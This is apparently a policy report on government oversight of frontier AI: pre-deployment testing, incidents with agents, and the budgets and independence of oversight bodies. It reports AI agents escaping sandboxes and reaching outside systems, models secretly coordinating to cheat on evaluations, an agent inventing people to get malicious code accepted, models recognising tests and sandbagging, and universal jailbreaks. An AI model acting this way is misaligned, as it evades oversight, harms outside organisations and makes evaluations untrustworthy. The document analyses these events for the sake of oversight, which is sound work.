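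The table shows how such a fall could change the cost of the Firefox attacks, which was $1,000 each. It uses three rates because hacking was not among the five tests. The slowest is the rate Roodman and Bye found two years after a model first reached a given score, and the middle rate is the low end of their range for games.

| Fall in cost | Cost now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
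| 13 times a year | $1,000 | $77 | $6 |
| 7 times a year | $1,000 | $143 | $20 |
| 4.7 times a year | $1,000 | $213 | $45 |

An attacker will probably choose targets with care if an attack costs $1,000, but at $6 it makes sense to attack almost anyone. Even at the slowest rate of decline, the cost falls to $45 in two years, and the EU took longer than that to get from political agreement on its AI Act to the start of enforcement.

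Real costs may fall more slowly than this. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr suggested that investors are subsidising part of the price. Another reader pointed out that finishing open-ended work also takes retries, checking and often a person to approve the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. The second objection is the stronger one for ordinary businesses, but it is weaker for attackers, who can test automatically whether an exploit works and do not need anyone's approval.

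### Removing a model that companies depend on

If a government decides that a model is unsafe after companies have built it into their services, it has to get the model removed. The House chairmen fear that this will be very slow for Chinese models. They compare it to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, where they say the response to an early warning "came far too late." A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural operators kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Years later, Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it.

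Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the report as warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. Those figures come from the experience with Huawei and ZTE, but the chairmen say that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Months is more plausible for any one company, because it can install new software without sending engineers to thousands of radio masts.

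Finding the models could take much longer. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product, and the companies that buy the product may not know where the model came from. There may also be no invoice to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that Airbnb and DoorDash, two of the three companies the committees studied, had never paid a Chinese developer. The chairmen therefore recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would be useful beyond the dispute with China, because any regulator that wants a faulty model replaced has to know who is using it.

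Companies can quickly come to depend on a model. Airbnb's assistant, for example, runs on a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen and handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. If one person could handle 50 a day, Airbnb would need 1,600 people to take over on the day it switched the assistant off. In practice it would look for another model, but would have to customise and test the replacement first.

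A government cannot recall an open-weight model after release, even if the model is dangerous. The same property makes depending on one safer for Airbnb in one respect, because its copies run on computers in the United States and Alibaba cannot cut them off. The chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, but such a restriction would not affect weights that Americans already have.

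The report is mainly about competition with China, and one of its proposals is an American programme to build open-weight models. Eleven days after the report came out, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, so companies now have an American alternative, though it is about three months behind the Chinese leader by Raschka's measure. American models would reduce the risk of hidden Chinese influence, but they would not make a dangerous model easier to recall, because nobody can recall Ergo either.

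### Agents that acted outside their limits

Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments in July and August 2026 and reached the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Cross counts five known cases.

In the spring, OpenAI was testing how well a group of its models could hack when the models began working together to cheat on the test. They set up a secret message board to exchange notes and ideas. Staff did not notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). The models ran on OpenAI's own computers, which should have made them the easiest kind to control, and the company could have stopped them at any moment had it known what they were doing.

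One OpenAI agent reached nonpublic files belonging to the Australian government and wrote files to an internal server. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that Australia opened a forensic investigation. After stopping an agent like this, investigators still have to work out what it read, what it changed and whether it left anything behind that could let someone back in.

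Kimi K3 also escaped from a closed test environment during cybersecurity tests in the United Kingdom. It used a mistake in the environment's set-up to reach the internet, where it looked for the test answers. The company Frontier Security revealed the escape, which caused no direct harm, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so everyone who runs a copy as an agent has to prevent this kind of escape without Moonshot's help.

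These cases are probably a small part of the total. Cross reports that UK AISI found agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Mills (2026) reports in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating that many incidents in late September. Many may be trivial, but a company that has to sort through tens of thousands of incidents cannot respond to each within hours, the way OpenAI responded to its flattering chatbot.

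*Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by 28 September OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models for the second time since July. A pause keeps a problem from growing, but it does nothing for the organisations the agents have already entered.

The public knows about the five cases because the three companies disclosed them. The US government has chosen to keep relying on companies' cooperation. In September President Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement, and by early November his administration had not explained how it would check that they did, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This arrangement is weak for catching incidents early, because a company cannot report incidents it has not noticed and may hesitate to report embarrassing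 ones.

### Switching an agent off

Switching off a chatbot leaves its users without answers, but switching off an agent may also leave a task half finished. If a company switches off an agent that pays its suppliers, somebody has to find out which invoices it had already paid. If a public office has let agents process benefit claims and moved its staff to other jobs, people will wait for their money when the agents are switched off. Stopping agents therefore becomes more disruptive as organisations hand over more work, and managers will be tempted to keep a suspect agent running while they investigate.

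Organisations can reduce that cost by preparing before they connect the agent to anything. According to TechInformed, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises them to decide in advance who owns the system, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. It also recommends "least privilege", or giving the agent access only to what its task requires. An agent that can only read invoices is much easier to switch off than one that can also pay them, and it can do less harm in the meantime. A tested manual procedure or a second model would also help, though the money spent on either may seem wasted until it is needed.

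The number of agents will make withdrawal and containment harder. According to Stewart, Epoch AI's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Most would do harmless work, but different companies and individuals would run them on a mix of hosted and open-weight models, and no single person or authority could stop them all.

The next table sorts the main harms by what can still be done about them once a model is in use. The table applies only if somebody has noticed the problem and, for hosted models, the developer is willing to act or a regulator has the legal power to force it to.

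| Harm | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering or misleading answers | Prevent, by restoring an earlier version | Reduce, if users choose to install a corrected version |
| Sexualised images of real people | Prevent new ones; only repair the damage from those already shared | Reduce, through hosting services and prosecution |
| Cyberattacks by criminals | Reduce, by monitoring use and closing accounts | Reduce, with faster security updates |
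| Help with making a biological weapon | Prevent, if the developer blocks it before anyone succeeds | Reduce, by controlling access to materials and laboratories |
| An agent breaking into outside systems | Reduce, with narrow permissions and constant monitoring | Reduce, if each operator takes the same precautions |
| Disruption when users lose a model they rely on | Reduce, with advance notice and a replacement | Prevent, unless a government orders them to stop using it |
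| Stolen data and altered files | Only repair | Only repair |
| Deaths | Cannot repair | Cannot repair |

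## What government and outside testers find, and what they need

A government that wants to keep a dangerous model from the public has to find the danger before release. UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's testing centre both examine unreleased models for this purpose. The US centre, recently renamed CAISSI, did the tests described below as CAISI.

### How a pre-deployment test runs

Testing an unreleased model requires an agreement because companies provide these models voluntarily. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed theirs in 2024, renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The new agreements cover tests before and after release, and companies may supply versions with weaker safeguards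 or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The testers then choose which dangerous abilities to look for. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems for abilities such as hacking, working unsupervised, evading human control, and chemistry and biology skills. The simplest tests are questions that a computer can mark. UK AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each of biology and chemistry. People with doctorates scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. The best models have scored higher than the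 biologists since 2024.

UK AISI also ran slower tests, because a high mark does not show that a model would help anyone in a laboratory. It had models write instructions for experiments, graded them on a ten-point scale, and checked some of the grades by trying the instructions in a laboratory. It also compared two groups of people without expert training. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus as those who had only the internet.

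Evaluators call this extra help "uplift". Uplift studies come closer than exams to measuring the danger, because their results depend on what people manage to do with the model. But they are slow, and their methods are still unsettled. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISSI, is taking comments on draft guidance for these studies until February 2027.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to get the model's best performance. A model that fails with poor tools may succeed with good ones, so a careless test makes a model look safer than it is. Much of the work goes into the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps. UK AISI's staff spent two weeks improving a scaffold for one leading model, which raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With their best scaffold, the model could succeed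 25% of the time while processing about an eighth as much text. A tester on a small budget can therefore miss an ability. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changed the models' scores and the apparent speed of AI progress.

Testing the safeguards is a separate job that requires the version of the model the public will get. Testers pose as attackers and search for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found one for every system it had tested. Jailbreaking one system took an expert 10 minutes, using a method that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new method.

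That is a large improvement, but seven hours is still only one working day. Both attacks also concerned biology, one of the subjects that companies defend best. More capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

Finally, the institute reports to the company, which decides whether to fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead. Test results can change that decision without a legal order. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts. This is encouraging, but adding safeguards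 costs a company much less than cancelling a model.

The public learns much less than the company does. The British institute AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Yet the 2026 evaluations of individual models on NIST's list of updates cover only Chinese models. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research on models and that Congress had been asking why since August.

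### Four published evaluations

UK AISI's trends report combines results from many models to show how fast their abilities are growing. Models usually attempted each task 10 times. Their success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. Also in 2025, a model completed for the first time a hacking task that normally requires ten years of experience. The institute also tested skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks or renting computing power. The best models' success rate on 11 such tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. These tasks are simplified, and models did worst at the later steps, such as keeping a copy running.

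The report estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, UK AISI had found that the doubling was getting faster and that recent models were ahead of its earlier trends, so even a careful report on AI abilities was out of date within half a year.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine sets of problems in five subjects. CAISI could run the model on rented hardware without DeepSeek's cooperation, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its set-up. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models that were about two months old, but CAISI (2026) concluded that it was about eight months behind.

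The two estimates differ mainly because of the choice of tests. On a public science exam, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private programming test built by CAISI, they scored 44% and 60%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them because DeepSeek's model did badly on them.

To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and gives the chance of success as

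1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On this scale, Opus 4.6 had about three times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. But results varied by subject. DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and well behind on abstract reasoning and hacking.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot had offered it as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, while the release could still be reversed. In one test, the model had to exploit 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, whereas the leading models did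 so for about 20 of the flaws on average.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of 10 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

Moonshot then released the weights. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for hacking, had reached only step 11 on average, so the release made a more capable hacking model available for anyone to download. A government that wanted to act on the published results would have had four days before Moonshot's planned release date.

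The fourth evaluation went wrong. In late July 2026 UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see what the models could do at their best. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

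Agents took unauthorised actions in about 8% of runs overall, but the rate differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These rates are rough. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. But faulty instructions cannot fully explain the unauthorised actions, because some agents with correct instructions also took them.

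| Evaluation | Testers | Time | Access | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's trends report | Not published | Two years of tests; two weeks on one scaffold | Varied by company | Not published for individual models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not published | Within April 2026 | Full weights | Nothing published |
| Kimi K3 | Not published | Results a week after hosted release | Hosted model, which allowed only some tests | Moonshot released the weights |
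| UK AISI's network test | Not published | Incidents from 25 to 28 July 2026 | Models with hacking filters off | UK AISI tightened its own security |

Outsiders need to know how many people tested a model and for how long. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether a test found nothing because the model was safe or because nobody looked for long. METR and OpenAI disclosed more in October 2026. They reported that two outside researchers with three weeks of deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, and that OpenAI had then extended the monitoring.

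### What a clean result leaves open

Even a long series of clean test runs cannot rule out a rare danger. If an agent does serious damage once in every 1,000 tasks, 122 test runs would have an 89% chance of showing nothing wrong, but a million tasks after release would produce about 1,000 damaging incidents. Testers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem. These figures assume that the test tasks resemble the real ones, which they often don't.

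The simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked had no defenders, set off no alarms and contained a route to the target that was built in deliberately. The model's success shows that it could attack a small, poorly defended company, but is little evidence that it could attack a bank. In that respect the test overstates the danger. Other tests understate it, because criminals have months to improve their tools while testers may have only days. Bengio, Clare and colleagues add that AI abilities are "jagged", meaning that a model may solve a hard problem and fail at an easier one. Testers therefore cannot safely assume that a model that fails one task would also fail another that looks harder.

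Tests also become less useful over time. On the three mathematics tests that CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, all four models in its comparison scored at least 90%, which leaves little room to tell them apart. When problems are public, developers may also have trained on them, deliberately or not. The Kimi K3 network is becoming less useful too, because four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best of them in seven of 10 attempts. Testing institutes have to keep building new tests and keep some of them secret, but secrecy makes it harder for other scientists to check the results.

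The most troubling problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models now do this more often and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Some can change their behaviour when they recognise a test, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent in a closed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

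A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI found that models can do this subtly when instructed to, but by the end of 2025 it had not caught one doing so unprompted. Its detection methods worked less well on a larger model with a more complex task, so the absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Cheating, by contrast, raises a model's score, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported finding it in all of its hacking evaluations.

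The July incident suggests that agents may also mistake reality for a test. UK AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed they were part of a fictional exercise. If an agent treats real people as characters in a test, it may harm them without a hostile goal. Making tests more realistic could make that mistake more likely.

Accurate test results can go out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users was one such change. An unchanged model can also become more capable when somebody builds a better scaffold for it. UK AISI estimated that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised success rates on a standard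 programming test by almost 40%. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A certificate without such conditions could be worse than no certificate, because customers might keep trusting it after the system had changed.

### The skills and access that testers need

A government can rent computers in a day and pay biologists to mark answers within a few weeks, but it will have much more trouble finding people who can get a model to perform at its best, invent a new jailbreak or build a test that no model has seen. People cannot learn this work simply from a manual, and few have had the chance to practise on unreleased models with their safeguards off. When CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*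 that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge".

Judgment probably takes longest to acquire. UK AISI had been testing models for more than two years when its agents misbehaved during a test. It had earlier accepted the risk of giving agents open internet access, and it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. General security monitoring caught the problem, because the institute had no system for watching the test live. The institute is now adding live monitoring, limiting internet access and checking that agents can solve their tasks by the intended route. An agency founded after the next scare would have to learn such lessons with more capable models, though it could start from UK AISI's published account.

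The incident also shows that testers need security engineers as well as AI researchers. An institute that holds the strongest models with their filters off is an attractive target for hackers, and the models may attack outsiders during its experiments. Companies have good reason to ask about its security before handing over a model.

Testers' skill cannot make up for some kinds of missing access. If a hosted model's filters stay on, testers can't tell whether it lacks an ability or is refusing to show it. If they see only its answers, they can't use methods that look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. Moonshot's hosting arrangements let the joint team run only some of its tests, even though two governments had supplied the expertise. CAISI had the full weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but weights don't include a list of the problems a model saw in training.

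Testers also need to see how a company uses its models before release. The agents that hacked Hugging Face came from inside OpenAI, and examining a finished product would not have revealed that risk. By July 2026 UK AISI had begun testing the systems that some frontier companies use to monitor their own agents. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further by examining training processes, how companies allocate computing power and the records of safety decisions, and by interviewing staff.

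One framework sorts audits into four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's own statements. Auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, even expert testers have to trust some of what a company tells them. Under many current arrangements, the company can also influence when outsiders test, what they look at and what they publish.

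## Staff, money and independence of today's AI oversight bodies

The United Kingdom's testing institute has eight or nine times the budget of its US counterpart, even though most leading AI developers are American. The EU AI Office has legal powers that neither of them has, but only part of its staff supervises frontier models.

### Budgets and staff

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in mid-2026 that it received £66 million per financial year and had more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the government's total backing at £360 million and reported a pay limit of £145,000 a year (about $195,000) for everyone except senior leaders.

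UK AISI has an unusual standing with developers. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States that got access to test it. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October. Spread over three years, that would add £40 million a year to its budget, an increase of about 60%.

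CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The British Treasury's October package included £10 million a year (roughly $13 million) just to study how AI will change jobs, which is more than CAISI's entire budget.

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission. Many of them do not supervise models, because the office also supports AI research and encourages European companies to use AI. One of its five original units dealt with regulation and compliance, and another with AI safety.

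The EU's 27 member states need specialists too, because national authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that the Act makes these authorities responsible for helping innovators, explaining the rules, supervising companies and punishing violations. They must also provide "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test a system under official supervision before selling it. Financial regulators have run similar schemes for a decade, which took a lot of staff time and directly helped only the few firms admitted. Ahern suggests that some member states never opened one partly because they lacked money and expertise. Those countries must now compete with Brussels for the same few AI specialists.

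In Asia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and China have set up or announced institutes similar to Britain's, but the large sums their governments advertise are mostly for building AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore has committed S$1 billion over five years to AI and aims to have 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028. India's national programme had gathered more than 38,000 AI chips by March 2026. A testing institute could borrow some of those people and chips, but neither figure measures oversight. China is the hardest to assess because it spreads AI duties over several sets of rules and publishes more about enforcement in some sectors than in others.

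The table compares the three main AI bodies with US regulators of drugs, nuclear power and aviation. The regulators' figures are rounded and date from 2024, before the Trump administration cut federal staff.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (November 2026) | $10 million | "Tiny", in AP's word | Usually just under $200,000 at most |
| UK AISI (mid-2026) | £66 million (about $88 million) | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Up to about $195,000, more for senior leaders |
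| EU AI Office (2025) | Paid from wider Commission programmes | More than 125, technical and other | EU civil-service scales |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $0.9 billion | 2,900 | Own pay system |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | $7 billion | 19,000 | Up to $400,000 for some scientists |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | $20 billion, including $1.7 billion for safety oversight | 45,000, including 7,500 in safety oversight | Own pay system |

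### Why the comparison misleads

The FDA's budget is about 700 times CAISI's, but the FDA regulates more than 20,000 approved prescription drug products, as well as food, medical devices, cosmetics and tobacco. Most FAA employees run air traffic control. Frontier AI has perhaps eight or ten leading developers, each with a few important models.

Staff-per-product ratios at other regulators don't help much in estimating how many officials AI oversight needs, because it is unclear what counts as a product in AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 31 employees for each of the country's 94 power reactors. At that ratio, a regulator overseeing eight AI developers would need about 250 officials if each developer counts as a reactor, but almost 1,500 if each major release does and every developer has six a year.

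Drug companies run and pay for their own clinical trials, and FDA reviewers examine the results. But UK AISI has to invent and run many of its tests itself, so it probably needs more people per product than an agency that mainly checks other people's evidence. The safety cases that Bengio and colleagues proposed would make AI oversight more like the FDA's.

Many employees of established regulators work outside the office. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and the FDA inspects factories in other countries. AI testers have done little comparable work so far, but they would do much more if governments required the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes.

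The older agencies have also had decades to learn from accidents and settle their methods. But their size has not always protected the public. The FAA had thousands of safety staff when it approved Boeing's 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

An AI institute's headcount leaves out officials elsewhere who oversee AI as part of another job. Britain has no general AI regulator and asks its data protection, finance and competition regulators to apply common principles within their own fields. This could work well for dealing with a biased lending system, but it adds little capacity to examine unreleased frontier models, where the shortage is worst.

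### Scoring capacity on paper

Prabhakar and colleagues offer a more systematic way to compare governments. An evaluator collects a government's official AI policies up to a fixed date, grades them against described levels and records the passage that supports each grade. The criteria include whether the responsible institutions could carry out what the policies promise. The framework treats resources separately from legal force, so a strict law does not make up for an agency's lack of staff. A country earns no points just for having a large economy, many AI workers or powerful computers.

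This is a sensible way to read policy, and tying each grade to a passage lets others check it. But the method measures what governments have written down, not enforcement. A government could therefore get credit for committing to employ experts even if the posts were vacant, and CAISI could lose a director without affecting the US score.

The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries and jurisdictions and includes some evidence of how they implement their policies. The Government AI Readiness Index covers 195 governments but mainly measures whether they can use AI for public benefit, and a government can use chatbots well without being able to detect their dangerous capabilities. For frontier AI, it would be more useful to know how many technical posts are filled, how long people stay in them, and how many models they tested before release.

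### CAISSI's year

CAISSI took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in 2026, but what happened to its leadership mattered more.

In April the administration hired a director for CAISSI and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). CAISSI still had no permanent leader in November, and the head of its parent institute, NIST, was also serving as its acting director.

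The centre kept testing models, but by August it had stopped publishing its reports on them. By then, OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that asks for this may care about safety, but it may also prefer one federal testing centre to a variety of state rules.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They were to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the same two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, about when its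 first director started and left.

AP reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

Some critics fear that political appointees could now change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry or the president. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that the public needs nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. AP contrasts CAISSI with the US road safety agency, which sets national standards, crash-tests cars and publishes the results, so buyers can look up how a car performed without having to trust the president or the manufacturer.

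Others think the move could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because a small testing centre without legal powers can affect a model's release only if someone influential listens to it. A call from the White House is more likely to make a company delay a model than a technical report from NIST is. The president has also made one of his most senior officials responsible for AI. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

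Both sides may be right, since the arrangement could give CAISSI's staff more influence within the government but less freedom to speak publicly. The loss of public reports began before the October plan, so the plan cannot explain it. Still, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are softening unpublished findings. If CAISSI resumed publishing and criticised American models as well as Chinese ones, the fear of political interference would be much weaker.

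An informal arrangement is also easy to reverse. Influence that depends on two White House officials' interest could disappear when either leaves, whereas a budget and a duty to publish that are both set by Congress would last longer. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, a 2026 Federal News Network commentary, argues that rebuilding the government's expertise has to start now.

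### UK AISI's independence

UK AISI is not independent of ministers either. It belongs to a government department, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had already advised the previous prime minister while she was the institute's chief technology officer. These ties help the institute be heard in government.

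In November its directors used that access to warn Prime Minister Andy Burnham that, while they stressed their uncertainty, they believed "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and promised to release it that afternoon (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

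The letter contrasts sharply with CAISSI's silence, but it also supported Burnham's plans to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency. The institute would show its independence more clearly by publishing a finding that embarrassed the government.

In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request for a meeting with the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute also keeps much of its research private. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how to get weapon instructions from a chatbot would help criminals. But Parliament cannot judge whether £66 million a year is well spent if it sees only the results the institute chooses to publish.

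Independence from companies is a separate problem. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs UK AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The sale removed an obvious conflict of interest, but it was expensive, because Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. Few governments can expect every useful expert to make that kind of sacrifice.

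The wider British government is also accepting help from companies whose models the institute tests. Its planned £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab will get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits may help the lab detect disease outbreaks, but they also give ministers another reason to stay on good terms with both companies. There is no sign that the credits come with conditions about oversight.

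### AI staff in Congress

Congress would have to pass any federal AI law and then check how CAISSI applied it, but few congressional staff specialise in AI. In October 2026, no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ a personal staffer who worked only on AI (Irwin, 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign*). Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was hiring what would probably be the first, on a fellowship for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Other members' offices usually assign AI to someone who also handles several unrelated subjects.

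Members of Congress get most of their technical knowledge from committee staff, who brief them and their offices. Moran does not sit on the committees most relevant to major AI bills, which is partly why he wants his own expert. The majority party hires most committee staff, so the Democrats' victory in the November elections will let them choose many of the next Congress's AI experts. Congress may lose some knowledge in the change, just as it takes up new AI bills.

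Congress's Office of Technology Assessment employed about 140 people to study scientific questions for both parties until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it to save roughly $20 million a year. A similar office today could tell members whether a company's description of a test made sense, though it could not test a model itself.

### Hiring and keeping specialists

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to recruitment. Many UK AISI employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, The New York Times reports. Someone who could earn $2 million elsewhere would take a pay cut of about 90% even at the institute's maximum salary. The institute has still recruited more than 100 technical staff. Employees get to examine unreleased models and influence national policy, and some see the job as a "tour of duty" for a few years. Appeals to duty may be less effective for an agency that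 keeps losing directors and no longer publishes its research.

Governments can also pay some specialists more. In 2016 Congress allowed the FDA to offer certain scientists as much as the president's salary of $400,000, about twice the usual federal limit. US financial regulators have their own higher pay scales because they compete with banks for staff. An agency cannot match the highest offers from AI companies, but it may not need to, because a smaller pay gap would help candidates who have a mortgage or children and cannot afford a short stint in government.

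Security clearances shrink the pool of candidates further. Testers who study biological weapons or work with intelligence agencies may need to see secret information, and officials can take months to check an applicant's background. US agencies can normally hire only citizens, though many AI researchers in the country come from abroad. Britain has been more flexible for at least one important post. An American, Xander Davies, leads the UK AISI team that attacks models' safeguards. An agency can reduce the problem by keeping most testing unclassified and requiring clearances only for the work that needs them.

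Slow hiring is especially harmful in AI because the technology changes so quickly. Suppose an agency takes 100 days to fill a post, roughly the US federal average, and 200 more to clear the new employee. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 131 days, as METR estimates, it will double more than twice in that time. The AI Security Institute credits its "unique structure" with letting it operate like a startup inside government. Its published figures are not enough to determine how much of its success comes from this structure rather than from its money or early start.

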